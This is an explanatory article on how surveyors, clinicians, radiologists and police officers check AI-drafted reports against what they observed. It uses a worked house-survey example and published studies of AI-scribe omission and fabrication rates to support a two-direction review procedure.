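# How professionals check AI-drafted reports against what they observed themselves

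## What is checked, and against what

Surveyors, engineers, doctors, radiologists and police officers write reports on things they have inspected, examined or witnessed. Buyers, colleagues and courts rely on these reports largely because a named person was there. Software built on large language models (programs that can write and summarise prose because they are trained on text to predict the next word) now produces the first draft of many such reports. The professional reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Signing makes the professional answerable for the whole text, including the parts the software wrote. Surveyors have had a professional standard on such tools since 9 March 2026, when *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), issued by their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), took effect.

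### One house, one survey

In a hypothetical inspection, a surveyor spends a morning in a 1930s semi-detached house in England. She finds a crack in the north gutter and gets a high moisture-meter reading on the chimney breast in the rear bedroom. She cannot see the roof void because the loft hatch is painted shut, and she notes this. The cellar smells musty, but the owner asks her a question and she forgets to write it down. She leaves with two pages of typed notes, some measurements and sixty photographs.

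*Home survey standard* (Parnham, 2019), the RICS rules for home surveys, lists what a surveyor's field record must contain: the construction and condition of the building, any limitations on the inspection, the checks the surveyor made and their results, and the dimensions, sketch plans and images. RICS confirmed in June 2026 that this first edition applies until a second replaces it. The record exists "to allow reflection" before the report goes to the client. It can also count for or against the surveyor, because isurv's *Document downloads* treats site notes as prima facie evidence of the surveyor's competence.

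After the survey, the surveyor gives her record to a drafting tool. According to RICS's *Defect Detection*, such tools use language-processing techniques to analyse the survey's notes, measurements and images and turn them into a structured report. RICS warns that the output depends heavily on the data the surveyor collected, and that she cannot always tell how the model interprets or prioritises this data. Products also differ in how much of the record reaches the model. SurveyorSuite, a British vendor, states on its site that its language model works from the typed site notes, while ordinary code handles photographs and measurements. With a tool of that kind, a crack that appears in a photograph but not in the notes cannot be included in the drafted text.

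The draft gives a description and a colour for each part of the house. Designing Buildings' *Home Survey Standard* lists red for serious defects, amber for defects that need repair soon but are neither serious nor urgent, green for good condition, and N/I for parts the surveyor did not inspect. The gutter is correctly marked amber. The roof void is marked green, with a line stating that the timbers are dry and sound. The draft has nothing about damp in the rear bedroom.

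The line about the timbers is a commission error, which is a statement that the software invented or that alters what the professional observed. A statement here means a single checkable assertion, such as "the north gutter is cracked". The missing damp reading is an omission, which is something the surveyor observed that matters to the report but does not appear in the draft. Whether something matters is a judgement. The colour of the front door, for example, does not matter to this report, so leaving it out is not an omission.

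Some errors look like both omissions and commissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test of drafting software on simulated medication histories, in which the software recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". This entry leaves out the allergy and also states something false, and the researchers counted it as a commission error.

### Four things that can disagree

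The house itself, the surveyor's memory of it, the field record and the draft can each conflict with any of the others. If she typed "south gutter" by mistake, the record doesn't match the house, and a draft that repeats the note exactly will be wrong too. The cellar is musty and she remembers that, but it is in neither the record nor the draft. A week later she may misremember the damp as being in the front bedroom, when the notes have the correct location.

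The field record also mixes first-hand observations, meaning things the signing professional saw, heard, measured or examined, with what other people told them. Parnham tells surveyors to ask the seller about past repairs and flooding, and to record the answers clearly. "Owner says roof renewed 2015" records a conversation. If the draft has "the roof dates from 2015", it presents hearsay as a first-hand observation.

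RICS asks surveyors to make sure that AI-generated content "accurately reflects the site conditions". The draft must therefore be checked against the house itself, but surveyors may no longer be there when they read it.

### Three ways to check

Reading the draft against memory takes the least effort. It exposes the green roof void, because she knows she never got the hatch open, and it is the only check she can make from her desk that might remind her of the cellar. Police1, a news site for police, describes an AI-assisted report in King County, Washington, that referred to an officer who was not present. Anyone who had been at the scene could catch that error without opening a file. Memory is less reliable for exact figures, and it cannot confirm what a person never noticed. The same article describes a police sergeant in Oklahoma City whose draft included the colour of a suspect's car,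 a detail the sergeant had missed. The colour may well have been correct, but the sergeant could check it only against the recording.

Reading the draft can also change what a professional remembers. The ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties advocacy group, argues that police officers should write their own account before reading one generated from camera footage, because later information about an event can alter a person's memory of it. The same psychology applies to a surveyor who reads "timbers dry and sound" before asking herself whether she saw any timbers.

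To check a draft against the field record, a reviewer finds the note, photograph or measurement behind each statement, then goes through the record to see what the draft has left out. The second step catches the missing bedroom damp. This check is good at catching altered figures and plausible inventions, but it can't catch mistakes in the record itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* examined how such mistakes pass through AI scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors, one scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. The scribes reproduced 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in rendering the patient's speech, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in rendering the clinician's, probably because the clinician's own words were also on the recording. A reviewer who compared these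 notes with the interpreter's version of the patient's words would often have found no discrepancy.

Records have gaps too, as they did long before AI. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were missing from the written record.

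Only a second visit lets the surveyor check the report against the house itself. She can see whether the damaged gutter is on the north or south side, and she may notice something she missed the first time, which her memory and notes cannot show her. But she has to make another journey, and the owner may have mended the gutter since the inspection, while the report describes the building as it was that day. Some doubts don't require a second visit. Parnham advises surveyors to ask the owner to open hatches and to tell the client if that doesn't happen. The roof void therefore needs only an N/I (not inspected) and a sentence of explanation.

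### Clinics, scans and police reports

The same four things exist in other professions. What varies most is the field record, and whether the professional can look again.

| Report | What the professional observed | Field record | Looking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home survey | The building | Notes, measurements, photographs | Possible for the price of a visit; the building may have changed |
| Clinic note | The patient and the conversation | Audio and transcript, if the clinic keeps them; any typed notes | The patient can return, but the consultation is over |
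| Radiology report | The scan | The stored scan, any dictated findings | The radiologist reopens the image |
| Police report | The incident | Body-camera video and audio, notes | Only on video, and only what the camera caught |

In a clinic, a microphone picks up the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, and the clinician reviews the note. An error can enter at each step. O'Kane and colleagues report a test on orthodontic records in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. The review defines a hallucination as information that is not present in the source, so a note that repeated "ten minutes" from the transcript would contain none. It would still contain a commission error, because the orthodontist said something else.

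A professional may have only their memory to check the draft against. Products differ in whether they keep the audio and transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate.

A second look is easiest in radiology. The scan is both what the radiologist observed and the core of the field record. It does not change, and a colleague can open it too, so omissions are recoverable, unlike a forgotten cellar. O'Kane and colleagues mention a comparison in dental radiology in which AI-generated reports were shorter than students' reports but contained fewer diagnostic findings. Anyone with the images could go back and look for the missing ones. A stored image covers only one part of a body at one moment, so a question about anything outside the frame needs a new scan.

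A police officer can rewatch an incident only on video, which is sometimes enough to catch an error in the draft. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) retells a case from Australia in which a draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the body-camera footage, she said there had been "no threats or anything like that". An officer who was testing the tool on a past case caught the contradiction.

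In other cases, the video cannot show whether the report is right, because the report has to cover what the officer perceived. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, made this point about the use of force, where the officer's perceptions are central to judging the encounter. "The language model was not there, only the officer was," he said, as quoted in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* Surveyors use their memory as evidence about a building, but an officer who used force must also report what went through their own mind.

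Some sign-off wording makes memory the benchmark. An officer in Gilbert, Arizona, declared that an AI-drafted narrative accurately represented "my recollection of the reported events", according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. Officers in Warren, Michigan, must attest that the text represents their perspective on what happened, the police commissioner said in WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Yet part of the tools' appeal is that they spare officers from having to remember. A sergeant in Wheat Ridge, Colorado, told CBS News that she no longer has to "go back in my memory" for what someone said, since the transcript has it. Officers who work that way are vouching for a recollection they did not need to draw on when drafting the report.

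### Evidence the software never received

Checking an AI summary of a contract is simpler than checking a report against one's own observations, because the software and the checker both have the full contract. A statement the contract doesn't support is an error, and any careful reader with both texts can find it.

None of that holds for the survey. The surveyor knows things that never entered the field record, so a draft can agree with every note and photograph and still mislead the buyer. She may also add a true sentence about the musty cellar that nothing in the record supports. A colleague who has not seen the house cannot check the draft against what she observed but did not record, and neither can an automated checker, a program that compares the draft with the field record and flags conflicts.

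How much of the evidence reaches the software depends on the tool. FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* distinguishes police systems that take typed facts, systems that interview the officer aloud, and systems that work from uploaded body-camera recordings with no direct involvement from the officer. The last kind works mostly from speech, although some products analyse video. The COPS Office (2025), the community-policing arm of the US Department of Justice, describes two products, Axon's Draft One and Truleo's Field Notes, that draft from audio alone. Police forces therefore encourage officers to narrate what they see as they see it, and the draft contains brackets for the officer to fill. A detective in Oklahoma City said that when officers there compared their own reports with the AI versions, they had to add missing information about half the time. One Oklahoma City draft,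 about a victim's dealings with a person who spoke no English, contained the victim's words but none of the other person's.

Clinicians have the same problem with anything that makes no sound. *Beyond human ears* points out that an audio-only scribe cannot capture body language or visible distress. The recording also misses a lump the doctor feels, unless the doctor describes it aloud. Adding video reduces omissions but does not eliminate them. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, 10 of the 46 errors made by the scribe with video and sound were omissions. Radiology comes closest to the contract, at least where the software drafts from the scan itself, because the radiologist and the software then have the same image. Even then, the radiologist may have learned something from a phone call with the ward.

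Before these tools existed, the surveyor drew on what she remembered while writing the report. O'Kane and colleagues describe the change as a shift from author to editor. As an editor, she has to recall the same things while reading a text that already looks finished.

### Counting what a reviewer finds

Two rates describe how well a person or a program does this work. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct statements, or of correct drafts, that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose a draft has 100 statements, of which 10 are wrong, and a program flags 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. A surveyor who checks its 17 flags will still find that 9 of them are on correct statements, because the draft has far more correct statements than wrong ones. Either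 rate means little alone, because a program that flagged every statement would have a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

Calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many errors there were. Researchers often plant a known number of errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find. In an ordinary survey nobody has a list of the errors, and the musty cellar would be on one only if the surveyor remembered it.

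## How AI drafts depart from what was observed

An observation can go wrong at four stages on its way into a draft: capture, transcription or image analysis, summarising, and filling a template with fixed headings. Each stage works from whatever the previous stage produced, so an observation that drops out early does not come back, although the software may write something plausible in its place. In the surveyor's case, the errors might look like this:

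| Stage | What the surveyor observed | What the draft has |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A musty smell in the cellar, which she never mentioned | Nothing |
| Transcription or image analysis | A moisture reading of 15%, which she dictated | A reading of 50% |
| Summarising | Staining that "could be condensation, could be the flashing" | Staining due to condensation |
| Template filling | A roof void she could not enter | Roof timbers dry and sound, marked green |

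### What the microphone misses

AI scribes tend to miss concerns that a patient raises in passing, as well as findings that nobody speaks aloud, as Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, points out in an interview in The Hospitalist. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, adding video removed almost all of the omissions that occurred with audio alone, so those facts were probably missing from the audio before the language model summarised it.

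A surveyor dictating as she walks round a house might say "damp here, quite high" with her hand on the chimney breast, but no one can tell from the recording which wall she means. A close-up photograph of a cracked gutter looks much the same on the north side of a house as on the south, so software can place the crack only from a caption, the order of the pictures or something recognisable in the background.

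### Misheard words and wrong places

Names and numbers are easy to mishear. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one note, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. In another, a long-term blood-sugar result of about 7.7% became 7.0%. Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The finished note doesn't show whether the speech recognition misheard "ibuprofen" or the language model replaced it later.

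Software can also record a statement correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, lists errors that physicians at the University of California, Davis, found in drafts of their own notes. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six products for Canadian primary care, reports that side conversations and multiple speakers affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes. A home survey can easily have both if the seller follows the surveyor from room to room.

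AI-drafted notes sometimes give an answer where the recording has no usable one. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone who may be having a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

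Confusion between left and right was rare in this material. A search found 35 possible cases, and checking confirmed only four. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) gives an example in which the draft of an ear examination left out which ear was examined. The low count offers surveyors little reassurance, because nearly every defect in a house has a location that could be recorded wrongly, whereas a typical consultation has few mentions of left or right.

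### Guesses that become facts

Summaries leave out words, including some that limit a claim. In one consultation, a heart trace (ECG) was still to be arranged with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. In another, the note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Fox and colleagues found 46 errors of these two kinds across all three products, and 44 were graded against a written clinical rubric as likely to change treatment or safety. At UC Davis, an instruction to continue a medicine under certain conditions became "take for one month".

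AI drafts can also miss a speaker's corrections. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the products recorded the thumb splint as treatment the patient had received. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists keeping an earlier statement after it has been corrected among the faults that may appear even when the clinician speaks clearly and places the microphone well. A surveyor who dictates "south gutter, sorry, north gutter" runs the same risk.

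People also state guesses as facts. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found that "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A clinician who writes "contusion" may remember having been unsure, but a language model has only the transcript. A surveyor who reads "condensation" in an AI-drafted paragraph has to remember for herself that she also suspected the flashing.

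### Headings that need filling

Templates add a further problem, because the AI may fill in a section when there is nothing to report. In one telephone consultation in the census by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Two of the three products wrote up examinations for telephone consultations in this way. The researchers confirmed 42 such findings in ten consultations and estimate that these represent about 13 distinct errors. They do not give a rate because they had no reliable count of telephone consultations.

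These notes recorded patients' reports as clinicians' observations. One note listed a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the clinic's own measurements, as an implausible 13.7°C. Other notes included checks or advice that never happened. A clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received that advice in the current consultation.

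Topaz observes that AI tools tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language. The roof void rated green is an example. A home survey has a section for the roof structure whether or not anybody saw it, and an AI tool is probably more likely to write there that the timbers are sound than that the hatch was stuck.

One product often left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the product's note format, because it happened in both note styles they requested from that product and in neither of the other two products.

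### One note in three

The census began with 57 recorded British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. Two of the three products used replayed audio. The third used transcripts and produced two styles of note for each consultation. Together, the products generated 565 notes.

A language model read every note twelve times, eleven times to look for a particular kind of error and once to look for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Many were the same error found in different readings, and Fox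 and colleagues estimated that there were about 265 distinct errors.

At least one surviving error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The products had no patient record, which in an ordinary clinic might have supplied the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication.

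Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings but in only 18.3% of notes from the scenarios into which the researchers had written traps. The rate also varied by product, from 21.3% to 42.3%, though the researchers decline to rank the products because the consultations reached them in different ways. They also cite an evaluation of four scribes at an Oxford hospital trust, in which accuracy depended on the clinical workflow rather than the choice of product.

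Language models did most of the counting, so the human checks matter. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings without knowing which had passed the panel's review, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both samples are small, and the study has no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether the scribes did worse than a doctor would have. The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI but used none of their commercial products in the census.

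### Drafts that people marked

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes on visits with their own patients. They assessed 356 of these notes, typically about four hours after the visit, and reported omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft misrepresented something said in the visit, for example by attributing a remark to the wrong person. The physicians thought 19 of the notes (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They gave 68% of the notes a perfect score.

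These physicians could notice when a note left out a finding that nobody had spoken aloud, because they had made the finding themselves. But they were relying on memory, they were early adopters assessing their own notes, and most of them assessed fewer notes than the project team had asked for.

The simulation at MedStar Health, a hospital group based around Washington, DC, instead used scripts to control what was said. Biro's team wrote the scripts from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the physician's, and one of two commercial AI scribes produced a draft from the conversation. The junior doctors then checked the 44 drafts for errors and found 127, in 31 of the drafts (70%).

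In a Veterans Health Administration study, researchers gave audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers. The human group included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters who did not know which notes came from software scored them on ten qualities, for a maximum of 50 points. Human notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the largest gap was 43.8 to 20.3, in a case of acute low back pain, and that the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness. The gaps were wider in visits where there was background noise or someone wore a face mask.

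The human note takers worked from the same recordings as the software and had not seen the patients either, so the gap must have arisen in how each turned the sound into a note. But the humans were writing for a test, without other patients waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient service, compared AI notes with notes that clinicians had produced in their usual practice. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy and clearly lower on thoroughness. Eighteen pairs of notes are too few to overturn the veterans' study, but it is plausible that doctors at work leave out more than doctors in an experiment.

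### Why omissions dominate

Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one of the MedStar products and 54% from the other. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribes, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found the highest share, 86.3%, but they had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts instead of testing a commercial scribe.

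Omissions arise partly because a conversation contains many more facts than a note has room for, and a relevant fact can get lost at any of the four stages. The marking method also affects how many omissions are found. Anderson and Kernberg both scored notes against lists of key elements for each case, and a marker with such a list will notice what is missing.

Clinicians leave things out of their notes too. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the British set, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. So a high share of omissions may partly result from condensing a conversation, whoever does it.

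In the census, by contrast, omissions were only 23.1% of the confirmed errors. The panel upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, because it is easier to dispute whether a fact should have been in the note than whether anyone said it. The panel also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. The researchers reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten for this reason. If the panel had upheld suspected omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

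Simulated consultations leave out many of the details that an AI tool would fail to record in a real one, since a researcher reading a patient's lines has no lump for the doctor to feel. Audits against a transcript have a similar limit, because they can't show that a draft left out a finding nobody said aloud. Surveyors and engineers do much of their inspecting in silence, so they should probably expect more omissions than these studies found if their tool works mainly from speech. Biro also suspects that omissions are the hardest errors for reviewers to spot, because a reviewer has to remember the missing detail without any prompt from the text.

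### Full headings, few figures

A study of disaster reporting shows that a draft can look complete when most of the important numbers are missing. Aid agencies issue situation reports, dated bulletins that help organisations coordinate their response. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 professional reports on five disasters with 261 reports that language models had drafted from Twitter posts.

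Kumar derived a list of 15 kinds of information from professional reports, including casualties, shelter, funding and the date of the data. Other language models then judged how fully each report covered the list. For Cyclone Idai, which struck in 2019, the best group of AI drafts scored 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports scored 0.821. That difference is too small to show that either was better, and three other judging models scored the professional reports higher. Still, the drafts included some information of most of the 15 kinds.

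The drafts did much worse on numbers. Across the three disasters with the most official material, they reproduced between 5.4% and 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The main cause was that most of these figures were missing from the posts the models summarised. Kumar searched each day's posts for the official figures and found exact matches for only 14.3% to 19.6% of them. Most of these matches were probably coincidences, because when Kumar checked 25 by hand, only four referred to the same thing. The models mostly repeated what they were given, since between 85.4% and 90.1% of the figures in the drafts appeared in the posts. A better model could not have recovered casualty counts that were absent from its input.

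The comparison has limits. Matching exact numbers misses quantities that are worded differently, and a figure absent from the official report may still be correct. The sample included only posts in English, both drafting models came from one developer, DeepSeek, and no inspector was involved in the drafts. Still, a survey can fail in the same way if it has a sensible paragraph on damp for every room but no moisture reading for the one wall that matters. Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources rather than its headings.

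### Why the published rates differ so much

Published error rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%, partly because studies count different things. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025) in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes. If these errors were randomly distributed, a 50-sentence note would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one. A vendor could therefore quote either 1.47% or 52% for the same notes, though real errors probably cluster, which would make the per-note rate lower than 52%.

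The strictness of the marker makes an even larger difference. Fox and colleagues had one model judge the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of their own notes twice, on the same evidence. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any error it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal reader about to sign the note. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A model from another developer, given the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes.

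Reported error rates depend largely on what counts as an error. In a study by one documentation vendor's research team, the share of notes with a flagged problem fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the team stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. An error rate for AI notes can also make the software look worse than it should if readers don't see the rate for human notes. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, several of whom work for the scribe vendor Suki AI, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians had written for the same visits.

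The number of errors found also depends on who or what checks the notes. Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the vendor whose scribe they were testing, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations across five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of them. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer flagged things that did not matter, but it is impossible to tell which from the two percentages alone.

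In the census, the two clinicians reviewed 46 suspected errors one at a time and accepted 45 as genuine, including all 13 that the strict panel had rejected. This suggests that a clinician may find few errors alone but still agree with most of those that someone else points out. Fox and colleagues caution that the clinicians may simply have deferred to the flags.

Rates are more similar when they use the same unit. Physicians at UC Davis reported an omission in 18% of notes, and the census confirmed an omission in 15.4%. The physicians relied on memory while the census used transcripts, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

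None of these percentages can be used as an error rate for house surveys. A firm that audited its own drafts would have to make the same choices about what to count, such as whether "some damage to the gutters" is an error when the surveyor saw a crack in the north gutter, and whether a damp warning counts as missing when it appears under "chimney breasts" but the buyer reads only the summary page.

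## Comparing a draft with the field record, step by step

A published error rate gives the surveyor a rough idea of how many errors to expect, but not of which lines in her draft are wrong. To find those, she has to check each line of the draft against the field record, then each entry in the record against the draft.

### Her own findings first

The surveyor lists her findings before she opens the draft, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to shift their own judgement towards it. She numbers each finding and writes one line giving the place, what she observed, any figure with its unit, how sure she is, and how she knows. "Rear bedroom chimney breast, high meter reading, measured" is enough. She also lists limitations, such as "Roof void, hatch painted shut, not inspected", since a draft can misstate these as easily as defects. She records anything the owner told her as the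 owner's account.

She builds the list from the notes, measurements and photographs together. If she remembers the musty cellar while doing this, she adds it with that day's date and marks it as a memory, so that anyone can later tell what she wrote on site from what she recalled at her desk.

This is also the time to decide which findings matter, because once she has read a fluent draft that omits a loose handrail, she may conclude that the handrail was never important. Experts often disagree about what matters. Fox and colleagues recount that in 2022 the team behind a set of recorded British consultations proposed a checklist for each one, because expert evaluators of AI-generated notes had disagreed substantially.

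### Splitting the draft into statements

Suppose the draft has this sentence: "The rear chimney stack leans slightly because of sulphate attack and needs rebuilding within two years." It contains at least four statements: the stack leans slightly, sulphate attack is the cause, the stack needs rebuilding, and the work should happen within two years. The first is an observation, the second is an inference, and the last two are advice. The software may have supplied both the inference and the advice. A surveyor who reads the sentence as a whole will recognise the lean and may accept the rest without checking it.

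A condition rating, such as an amber box beside "gutters", needs a source in the field record just as a sentence does, and buyers may read the colours before the prose.

### From the draft to the record

For each statement in the draft, the surveyor finds the note, photograph or measurement behind it and writes the finding's number in the margin. The source has to support the whole statement, including the place, the figure and the degree of certainty. A close-up of a cracked gutter shows the crack but may not show that the gutter is on the north side. A note that reads "poss. condensation" does not support an unqualified "condensation" in the draft.

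Each statement then agrees with its source, conflicts with it, or has no source. A statement without a source may still be true, because the surveyor may remember what it describes. If she does, she adds it to her list as a memory. Otherwise, she removes it from the report, however plausible it sounds.

A draft can pass this check and still be incomplete. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions in summaries, points out that established automated measures of factual accuracy have the same limit, because they mainly test whether the source supports what the summary contains.

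### From the record to the draft

The surveyor now takes her numbered list and looks for each finding in the draft. She can check in a few seconds whether finding 23 is there with the right room and figure, which is much easier than judging whether anything is missing from twenty pages of prose. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of AI summaries of hospital records, attributes the difficulty of finding omissions to the lack of a fixed set of claims to verify, and a numbered list provides one.

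It probably helps to write down a yes or no for every line. When Fox and colleagues had language models look for omissions in clinical notes, most of the improvement came from having the models give a verdict on each fact and from acting on those verdicts. Supplying the list of facts alone did less. People may respond differently, but a surveyor who only glances between a list and the draft can easily believe she has checked the draft.

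Even a careful reviewer can miss a finding that is included in one part of the report but left out of another where it belongs. The damp reading may appear in the room-by-room description but not on the summary page, or the other way round, and a reviewer who finds it once will tick it off. Fox and colleagues' automated methods failed in the same way, and the researchers describe this as an open problem. The surveyor can reduce the risk by listing, beside each important finding, every place in the report where it should appear.

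Researchers who count both invented and omitted content need two denominators. Asgari and colleagues reported invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The omission rate is based on the transcripts because a missing fact has no sentence in the note to count. A reviewer who checks only the statements in a draft can miss most of its errors. *OmitEHR* cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Tracing the summaries' statements back to the chart could have revealed at most five of those 51 problems.

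### Deciding which side is wrong

A mismatch between draft and record shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. The surveyor needs a further piece of evidence, such as a second photograph, a measurement or a clear memory. Three invented cases show the possibilities:

| Conflict | Further evidence | Verdict | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft has sound roof timbers; the note has a hatch painted shut | She remembers failing to open the hatch | Draft wrong | Corrects the draft to "not inspected" and gives the reason |
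| The draft has a cracked north gutter, taken from a photograph; the note has the south gutter | A wider photograph shows the crack above the north door | Record wrong | Keeps the statement and adds a dated correction to the notes |
| The draft has a cracked pane in the bathroom; the note has it on the landing | No photograph, and she cannot remember | Undecidable | Goes back, or tells the client that the pane's position is uncertain |

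The field record usually deserves more weight than the draft because it was made closer to the inspection, but a surveyor who always follows it will sometimes replace a correct detail in the draft with a mistake from her notes, such as changing "north" to "south". When the record is wrong, she should leave the original entry legible and write the correction beside it, because the entry is still evidence of what she wrote on site.

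When the evidence doesn't settle a point, the professional decides whether to go back or state a limitation based on how much the point matters and whether another look could settle it. A cracked pane hardly justifies a return visit, and the owner could send a photograph. A damp reading that could belong to either of two bedrooms probably does justify one, because the buyer's builder will open up whichever wall the report names. A clinician may be able to phone the patient. A police officer whose camera was pointing the wrong way cannot look again, so the report has to state what the officer could not establish. In all of these cases, the professional should not keep the draft's version just because it reads well.

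### Sixty findings and fifty-five statements

The figures in this example are invented. The surveyor recorded 60 findings, and the software drafted a report of 55 statements from them. To keep the arithmetic simple, each statement covers at most one finding.

Fifty-two statements are right. Two others change what she found. The draft says the roof timbers are sound, although she could not enter the roof void, and it gives the width of a 2 mm crack as 12 mm. One more statement, that the hall smoke alarm worked when tested, has no basis in her findings, as she never pressed the button. The draft therefore covers 54 of her 60 findings. The six it omits include the damp reading in the rear bedroom.

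| Error | Number | Tracing the draft to the record | Tracing the record to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered finding | 2 | Can expose it | Can expose it |
| Invented statement | 1 | Can expose it | Cannot |
| Missing finding | 6 | Cannot | Can expose it |

Tracing the statements back can expose at most three of the nine errors. Tracing the findings forward can expose eight, so it is the better choice if she has time for only one pass. But it would miss the invented statement about the smoke alarm, which a family might rely on. Comparing the totals would not help much either, because the invented statement offsets one of the six missing findings and leaves a difference of only five.

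The table gives what a perfect reviewer could find. Suppose that a real one finds two-thirds of the commission errors and one-third of the omissions, rates that are also invented. On average she catches two of the three commission errors and two of the six omissions. The number left in the signed report is

3 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 1 + 4 = 5.

She misses more than half of the errors, and four of the five she misses are omissions. If she caught every commission error but no more omissions, four errors would remain. If she instead caught two-thirds of the omissions, three would remain. Working harder on the second direction, which finds omissions, helps more here because the draft has twice as many omissions as commission errors.

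The same calculation shows that an overall detection rate can mislead, because it depends on the mix of errors as well as the reviewer's skill. This reviewer finds four of nine errors, or 44%. With the same skill, she would find about 39% of the errors from the MedStar scribe whose errors were 83% omissions, and about 49% from the one whose errors were 54% omissions.

This comparison assumes that the field record is correct and complete. If one of the 52 "right" statements repeats a mistaken note, the draft contains a tenth error that neither pass will reveal.

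### Can a reader find what is not there?

If an argument from legal drafting is right, much of this procedure cannot work. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appellate court, separates the errors in AI-drafted court filings much as this example does. A lawyer can detect a fabricated citation by searching a legal database, but nothing in the draft shows that a controlling precedent is missing. Williams concludes that a lawyer can discover the omission only by repeating the research herself, and that reviewing the output cannot satisfy her duty "even in principle".

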